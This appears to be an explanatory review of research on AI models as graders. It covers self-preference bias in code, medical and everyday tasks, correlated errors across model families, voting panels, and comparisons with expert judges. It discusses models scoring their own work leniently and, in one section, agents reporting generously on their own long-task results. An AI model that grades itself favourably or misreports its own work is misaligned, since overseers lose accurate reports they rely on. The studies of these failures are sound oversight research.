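On HealthBench, the reference grades came from a majority vote of five large models. Compared with those grades, GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 11 points higher. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

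Five of the twelve graders had ratios below 1 on HealthBench, meaning they were stricter with their own answers. The two Llama 4 models were the clearest cases, even when the researchers compared them only with models that gave answers of similar quality. Under the same restriction, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so whether it appeared stricter with its own answers depended on the choice of comparison. The panel was also a problem because every model family had a vote on its own answers. Without the other OpenAI model's vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

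In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on medical questions. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. This controls for the quality of the answer, because both ranks are for the same answer.

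On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside graders did, out of a possible seven. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The effect was about the same when the graders had no rubric (1.26 places) and about half as large on simulated consultations with patients (0.53 to 0.62). Including several follow-up experiments, the study covers 13,760 judgements.

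These figures are hard to compare between models. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 ranks, but the outside graders already placed its answers about second on average, so the largest possible bias was about one rank. The bias may not show up in scores at all. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outside graders did, presumably because it marks all answers strictly, but it still ranked its own above 94% of the rival answers.

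Hiding the models' names made little difference to the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the graders which model had written each answer to 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 ranks to 1.15.

The outside graders in this study are AI models, not physicians. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so we don't know whether they would agree with the model or the panel. If Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answer to nearly every question, its ranking was right and the panel's was wrong. A model may also write and grade by the same preferences. If it favours long lists of caveats, it will include them in its answers and score them highly, while other graders may give them less weight. Running a program shows which grader was wrong about code, but the clinical study shows only that models rate their own answers more highly than other models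 do.

### Stronger models are not reliably fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by pairing answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs that didn't include its own work.

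Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The pairing was imperfect, since human experts agreed with it on only 80% of a set of deliberately close cases. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to choose other models' answers.

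Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's capability is often unrelated to its fairness, and that more capable models are sometimes more biased. Other experiments support this. Chen's team found that the strongest models favoured their own wrong answers most in maths and factual questions, and much of the self-preference that remained after Roytburg's control was in the larger models. The most accurate grader of code in Pombal's study had the highest ratio. In the clinical study, the two most biased graders ranked second and fourth as writers. However, stronger models make fewer errors, so they have fewer wrong answers to favour, as the comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed.

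A model's self-preference also varies with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as lenient with its own code as with unrelated models' code, was roughly neutral on its own medical answers, and strongly favoured other models' answers to everyday requests. The scheduling company therefore can't assume that a published figure for a model's self-preference applies to sales e-mails.

Having the grader reason before it gives a verdict is a common suggestion, but the evidence conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. With the control for hard questions, Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning. In Pombal's study, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on IFEval increased its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. That can happen if reasoning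 removes more of a grader's errors on other models' work than on its own. Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison, in which the grader chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the most biased models.

### Familiarity, recognition and shared blind spots

One proposed cause is familiarity. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text is almost always unsurprising to it. If a grader rates unsurprising text highly, it will favour its own work even when it cannot identify the author. Pombal and colleagues tested this by looking only at the quarter of outputs that were least surprising to each grader. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should have dropped to 1. It did on IFEval and nearly did on HealthBench, but it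 was still 1.48 on code.

The same study gives some support to self-recognition, the explanation from 2024. The researchers asked nine graders whether they had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the outputs that a grader correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to identify. This is only a correlation. A grader might identify a program as its own because it has already judged the program correct.

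Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated recognition from writing style by having models choose from prewritten sentences. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence requirements for a story, then scored all ten models' selections from 1 to 7. Each model still had recognisable habits in what it chose, and a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

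Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same score. An analysis that included those two and let the effect vary between graders also found no significant self-preference. At least on this task, sharing the author's tastes was not enough to bias a grader.

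Labels alone changed the graders' scores. Chae and colleagues showed the graders selections labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Selections with the "own" label averaged 4.9 and those with the "other" label 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. The clinical study found almost no effect from showing names, perhaps because a model doesn't reliably connect a product name with itself, whereas "your own" is explicit.

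A company could easily add such a label by accident. The prompts "Check the reply you wrote" and "Check this reply from another AI" may produce different scores for the same e-mail, so the safest wording doesn't mention the author. Neutral wording can't hide the author if the model grades its draft in the conversation where it wrote it, because the conversation shows whose draft it is.

Graders can have the same blind spots as the model they grade without recognising its output or finding it familiar. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code will probably misread it again when it grades the code, so the faulty program looks correct. This fits Roytburg's finding that graders often accept other models' wrong answers to questions they got wrong themselves. It also fits an odd result in Pombal's data, where GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrongly passed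 about 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own and 3% of unrelated models'. Self-recognition can't easily explain why a grader would be more lenient with a related model than with itself. Overlapping blind spots could explain it if GPT-5's mistakes were also harder to spot.

The explanations call for different remedies. Rewording the text might reduce the effect of familiarity, and leaving out the author's name should reduce the effect of labels. Neither helps when the grader shares the writer's blind spots. In that case, the grader needs information the writer lacked, such as an expert's reference answer, or has to be a model with different gaps. Shared blind spots seem to be the largest cause of the problem on tasks with checkable answers, though GPT-5's treatment of its own code seems too lopsided for them to be the only cause. The cause of the clinical rankings is still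 unknown.

### Agents that report on their own results

An AI agent on a long task often does the work, judges how well it went and writes the report its user reads. Suppose the scheduling company has an agent rewrite its e-mail instructions, and the agent reports that bookings have gone up and the replies are clearer.

Bookings are a number that someone else can check, so the company should count them in its own calendar.

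No such number supports the claim about clarity. The agent makes the claim in the same conversation in which it did the work, and the experiment with labels gives a reason to expect it to judge its own work generously. It is hard to guess how generously, because none of these experiments asked agents to report on a long task. A salesperson could test the claim by reading a mix of old and new replies without knowing which are which.

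## Experiments on using a different AI model as the check

A company that doesn't trust a model to grade the e-mails it wrote can have another developer's model grade them. This removes self-preference in the narrow sense, because the grader is no longer marking its own text. But the two models will still share blind spots unless they tend to make mistakes on different e-mails.

### How often two models make the same mistake

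Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They did the same for 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This leaves out right answers, on which good models agree anyway.

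Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Using a different company's model didn't help much. Pairs from the same company picked the same wrong option only about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions, and 2 points more often on Helm, than otherwise similar pairs from different companies.

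Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who didn't know the answer would also tend to pick the more tempting wrong options. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline for 18 models from six families. For each pair, it estimated from the other models' answers how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was, then tested whether the pair failed together more often than those estimates predicted. It still found statistically significant excess agreement. But this baseline excludes misconceptions that all the models share, which a company would want to count, so the true overlap probably lies between the two measurements.

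A high correlation between errors is even harder to interpret in forecasting, because an event that nobody expected gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, but the errors of excellent forecasters would also be strongly correlated.

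### Graders favour models that err as they do

Kim's team also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This is a crude way to grade, but it shows how the bias arises. Each grader inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The inflation tended to be larger for models from the grader's own provider. Models more accurate than the grader lost marks, as Soboroff warned.

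Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine graders that marked free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The graders marked 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and showed how similar each model was to each grader.

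Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel's similarity measure therefore subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach, and divides by the most that could remain:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64 questions on average and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3 more, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. Suppose instead that both are right on 72 and give the same wrong answer on 8. They then agree on 80%, and their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. If they had given different wrong answers on those 8 questions, their similarity would be 0.19. If both models were 90% accurate, 80% agreement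 would be slightly less than expected by chance, so their similarity would be just below zero.

The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. So if two models are almost evenly split between the same two options but lean different ways, they don't count as opposites.

All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This is partly justified, because accurate models resemble an accurate grader. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

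Goel and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, because nobody has yet made a model less similar to a grader without also changing its abilities. Kuai and colleagues found a matching pattern with their stricter measure. The more a grader's failures overlapped with another model's, the more of that model's wrong answers it tended to approve (correlation about 0.5).

### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

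Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim's team found the same, even after accounting for company, size and architecture. If the trend continues, AI graders will become less independent of the models they grade just as the remaining errors become too subtle for people to find.

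Those models are now old, and many were small. Newer evidence mostly supports the worry but doesn't test the trend directly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen gave 330 problems from MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), votes among different models improved accuracy most when the models' errors were least correlated. For equally strong frontier models on two hard tests, the gain was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

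*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fits the trend less well. On its 62 tasks, the models that did badly had the most similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.90. But 62 tasks is a small sample, and the study measured how far answers drifted, not which wrong option a model chose.

A faulty answer key can also make models look alike, because every model that answers correctly is scored as making the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged possible answer-key mistakes in 5.5% of the items, and removing those items hardly changed the models' shared errors.

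Even if the trend is real, fewer errors may get past a stronger pair of models, because the model doing the writing makes fewer to begin with. The errors that remain are the ones a second model is least likely to catch, so expert review is most useful for them.

### Another family, or a more accurate grader?

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims. For the comparison between families, they took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both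 models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second type of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

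Suppose a model and its grader each accept 20% of false claims. If they are from the same family, with a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Using a grader from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Using a more accurate grader from the same family, one that accepts 15% of false claims, lowers it to 8.1%. If the grader from the other family is less accurate and accepts 25%, the figure is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit of changing family.

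The shared error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a company would learn much more from testing a few candidate graders on its own e-mails than from knowing who developed them. The models in Gorbett's paper judged fixed claims that neither model in a pair had written. According to the paper, errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

Gorbett's team also developed a test that finds some shared errors without expert labels. It presents a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two graders each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The scheduling company could ask each grader whether a reply answers the question about patient data and, separately, whether it leaves that question unanswered. The test misses cases where both graders accept the false claim and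 reject the true one, because correct graders would also accept one claim and reject the other. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers.

### A grader built differently

Most AI graders are language models that write out an explanation with the verdict. A decision model instead receives the text and a fixed set of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer with no explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers that people had already marked, 5,003 verdicts in all.

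The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and far cheaper. Jev cost about six cents for the whole job, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost roughly $20, or 325 times as much. But the two kinds of grader often made the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of three language models. The language models had given the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and the same human mark. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

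"Wrong" here means different from the human mark, and the human markers often disagreed with one another. They were split in 62 of the 72 confident errors on texts that several people had marked. The criteria may also have left out conventions that the human markers knew. On essays by learners of English, people gave one of the two highest levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the language models did so in at most 4.2%. If a missing convention is the cause, the company needs to rewrite its rubric rather than replace the grader. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one version of the Decider, using the same written criteria, matched the human marks on those essays about as often as the human markers matched one another.

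Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model grades everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a language model. This saved money but added little accuracy. With inexpensive language models as the second stage, the cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the correct answers. The language model could not correct the decision model's confident errors because it never received them.

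### Panels and majority votes

A company can also have several models vote. Pombal and colleagues tried this with five graders, each from a different model family, on requests where a program can check whether the instructions were followed. The majority vote was at least as accurate as each grader alone and reduced self-preference, but didn't remove it. One of the five votes on each answer could still come from the model that wrote it, and the other graders could share that model's errors. The gain came mainly from including good graders, and less from using different families. Disagreement among the graders also helped identify the criteria on which self-preference was high.

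Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For $k$ graders whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

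$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth only 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the total from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.94.

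The table compares the votes with the best single model on Kohli's four tests and on the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models answered questions instead of grading answers.

| Test | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
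| Most plausible explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two chatbot answers, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because a company can't know which model is best until experts have labelled some outputs. On MNLI, the nine graders averaged 67.5%, so the vote was clearly better than a grader picked at random. A panel is a reasonable way for a company with no labels to guard against picking a poor grader, but a company with labels will usually do better by using them to find the best one.

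On the same test, all nine graders agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those 319. When at least one grader disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A company can therefore send disputed e-mails to a salesperson first, but it should also have the salesperson check a sample of the unanimous ones, since some of those grades may be wrong too.

Whether a majority vote helps depends on how the errors overlap across the whole panel, and you can't tell this by comparing models two at a time. Suppose three graders each misjudge two of four e-mails, and any two graders share exactly one mistake, so the correlation between each pair's errors is zero. If all three share the same mistake, the majority is wrong about only that e-mail, but if each pair shares a different mistake, the majority is wrong about three of the four.

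In the second case, at least one grader is right about every e-mail, but you can't tell which one from the vote. Likewise, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3%, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen tried to predict which of 15 models to trust on each question and gained almost nothing over always using the best one. On the numerical estimates, averaging the answers of 15 small models didn't reduce the systematic error. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have shrunk it almost fourfold.

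Choosing the panel more carefully helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to compare the writing of 38 models. If two models' answers to the same prompts compress much better together than apart, the texts share a lot of structure. Panels of five models chosen for differences in structure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. This method needs no expert labels. Kuai's team used labels to give less weight to graders whose errors overlapped with those of other graders or the model under test. This weighting was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a plain majority vote, though in three of Kohli's four tests the best single grader also beat a plain vote by about that much or more.

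### Checks that don't rest on a model's opinion

If a program fails a test when it runs, it doesn't matter how many models thought it would pass. On 7.9% of the coding tasks in Chen's study, every model failed, so any vote among their answers would have chosen a faulty program. Running the programs exposed these failures.

Programmed checks have their own errors. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter that could be a multiple-choice answer, so it misread long replies and overstated the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26 percentage points. Unlike a shared misconception, such a fault is easy to fix once somebody finds it, and Chen regraded the stored answers without rerunning the models.

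A grader that gathers evidence before it decides falls between a programmed check and an opinion. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations that call for one. In the first, the outcome lies outside the text, in a file, a database or a web page. In the second, the verdict depends on a fact that the grader may not know, such as whether a dosage matches the current prescribing information. The grader can run the code, inspect the file or look up the source, and base its verdict on the result. Having several models vote doesn't meet the survey's definition, because a vote by itself adds no evidence.

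Letting the grader look things up addresses shared blind spots more directly than using a model from a different developer. If both models are wrong about where the scheduling company stores patient data, a grader that relies on what it already knows will repeat the error, but one that opens the hosting contract can correct it. The grader still decides what to look up and how to interpret it, so it can skip an important check or misread a document. Text written to mislead AI graders can also influence it, whoever developed it.

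You et al. compared five graders of this kind on three existing tests and found uneven gains. Those tests mostly ask which of two answers people prefer, and looking things up often can't settle that. The graders' advantage should be larger on claims with a definite source, but the survey concludes that researchers still need tests that measure how reliably these graders find and use evidence.

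## AI graders compared with professional judges

To test whether an AI grader judges as a professional would, researchers have experts and the grader judge the same outputs separately, then count how often their verdicts match. Comparing AI models with one another cannot show whether any of them matches professionals. A good study also has a second expert judge each output, because experts disagree too. If two salespeople reach the same verdict on only 75% of the scheduling company's replies, a grader that matches each of them 75% of the time is doing about as well as a third salesperson might.

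*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early result. When GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers, it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but agreement with people is still the usual measure of an AI grader.

### What 80% agreement can hide

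Suppose experts approve 85 of 100 replies and reject 15. Two graders each agree with them on 80 replies.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed (of 85) | 75 | 66 |
| Bad replies passed (of 15) | 10 | 1 |
| Agreement with the experts | 80% | 80% |
| False pass rate | 67% | 7% |

Grader A lets through two thirds of the bad replies. Grader B sends 19 good replies back for checking but stops 14 of the 15 bad ones. Most companies would much prefer B, but the agreement figure doesn't distinguish it from A.

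Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement in the same way as the similarity measure that Goel's team used. Grader A and the experts each pass 85% of replies, so they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance. Grader A's kappa is therefore only 0.22, compared with 0.48 for Grader B. Kappa is a better summary than raw agreement, but it combines the two kinds of error into one number, so a company also needs the false pass rate.

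A grader can also rank outputs correctly but score them all too high or too low. If it scores every reply two points higher than experts would on a ten-point scale, its ranking will match theirs, but it will still pass some replies they would reject.

### Business decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had 47 experts grade six leading models on 413 business problems, then tested whether an AI judge would give the same results. The researchers at Sovrano AI used CVs and interviews to check that the experts had business and management experience in Europe, though not necessarily as executives. The experts' monthly stipends were based on typical pay for early-career professionals.

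The experts wrote the problems from cases they had worked on. In one, the head of a German grocery chain has to raise profit margins and revenue without taking on too much debt. The options are to open 300 shops in northern Italy, form a joint venture there, or invest mainly in Germany and run a small Italian trial. The task is to recommend one of them to the supervisory board in a one-page memo. For each problem, the expert who wrote it also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. The grocery checklist included estimating the investment needed and dealing with the political risk of job losses.

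Authors had to rewrite a problem or its checklist until another AI model judged that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average. The low scores that follow therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the problems and don't show how often the models would fail on a typical day's work.

Two experts in the relevant field graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the field, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality. They also marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, and ranked the answers. One problem took about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the problem if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist.

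| Model | Problems solved | Average quality, experts | Average quality, AI judge | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
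| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

For 33 of the problems, the experts who had written the grading checklists also wrote answers, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers. The human answers solved 92.4% of these problems and Fable 5's solved 39.4%, but the people writing them knew what the graders would look for. The gap was much smaller on the five general qualities, where people scored 4.33 and Fable 5 scored 4.04. The graders still ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, so having written the checklists probably explains only part of the human lead.

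The AI judge was DeepSeek v4-Pro, whose developer had no model in the test. It filled in the same forms as the experts for every answer. Arnal and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. DeepSeek agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. Tau was 0.47 between DeepSeek and an individual expert, which means they put 73.5% of pairs in the same order (ignoring ties). Between two experts it was 0.34, or 67% of pairs.

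This can happen when experts make random errors and the grader makes fewer. Suppose every pair of answers has one right order and each expert identifies it 79% of the time. Two such experts would agree on 67% of pairs (0.79² + 0.21²). To agree with each of them on 73.5%, DeepSeek would have to be right about 90% of the time, making it a better judge than a single expert.

That is the most favourable reading. If the experts disagreed because their professional opinions differed, there was no single right order. DeepSeek may also have relied on general signs of a strong model, such as polish, rather than assessing which answer was better on the particular problem. The six models differed a lot in quality, so this would have been enough to judge many pairs correctly.

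Arnal and colleagues instead call the high agreement an artefact of exaggerated scores. DeepSeek did exaggerate, putting Fable 5 and Mistral Large 1.82 points apart on the general qualities, while the experts put them 1.10 apart. But tau depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores wouldn't change it.

The exaggeration matters more when a company is checking a model against a standard than when it is choosing among models. DeepSeek and the experts put all six models in the same order, so a company choosing among them would have made the same choice with either judge. But DeepSeek found that GPT-5.5 typically meets 51% of the checklist, while the experts found 58%. No fixed adjustment would correct this, because DeepSeek's checklist marks were about 1 point too low for Fable 5 and almost 11 too low for Mistral Large.

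The researchers conclude that human evaluation is still unmatched on such problems. Their data support this conclusion for absolute scores but not for ranking models, and they tested only one AI judge.

### Research proposals

An AI judge did much worse at judging which research to pursue. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

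The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussing them and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, preferred the one that researcher scored higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, picked that proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance. None of the other models clearly beat chance, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.

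Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway, which led to some of their errors. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals responding to the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. This may be because the models' written explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

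More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The 77% should be read as carefully as the 60%, since it covers pairs that the researchers selected for a clear difference somebody had seen. Before any discussion or selection, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which would have produced better research. The test therefore shows that models don't share the researchers' taste, but not whether that taste is right.

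### Medical answers and professional work

The strongest evidence for AI graders comes from medicine. In *HealthBench*, the set of medical conversations that Pombal's team later used, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a single written criterion. The measure gave equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed, so a grader could not do well by passing everything. In five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

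Physicians had already decided what good medical advice looks like when they wrote the criteria, so GPT-4.1 only had to check whether an answer met them, for example by telling the patient to go to hospital. Good average agreement also doesn't rule out favouritism. On the same test, Pombal's team found that GPT-5 graded its own answers leniently.

Results are less clear for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take people about seven hours each on average. One asks an account manager at a medical equipment maker to prepare a quote for a prospective client. Experts compare the AI system's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also describes an automated grader built to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed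 with one another 71% of the time.

The grader therefore agreed with experts about as often as a second expert did, but the experts' own agreement was low. Two professionals who saw the same pair of documents disagreed in almost three cases out of ten. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, points out that little is known about how the experts compare the work. They may judge as a paying customer would, or by superficial qualities. If superficial qualities sway the experts, an automated grader that copies their judgments will reward those qualities too.

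As of February 2026, GDPval's official scores still came from experts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Gemini compares one model's work with another's, so the results rank the models but don't measure how often any of them meets a professional's standard.

Two similar tests use different kinds of graders. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as animating a set of earbuds, and people judge whether the AI system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and an AI model checks each answer against a list of separate facts. Brand and Burnham find AI grading reasonable there because the criteria are relatively objective, but they don't base this on a comparison with expert graders.

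### University essays

Essay marking is a useful test because universities already have experts, written criteria and years of marked work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026), from a project led by researchers at Cambridge and two other UK universities, reports how Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for their degrees. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model and used a fifth of the essays to choose the best. They then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

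| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference (marks out of 100) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

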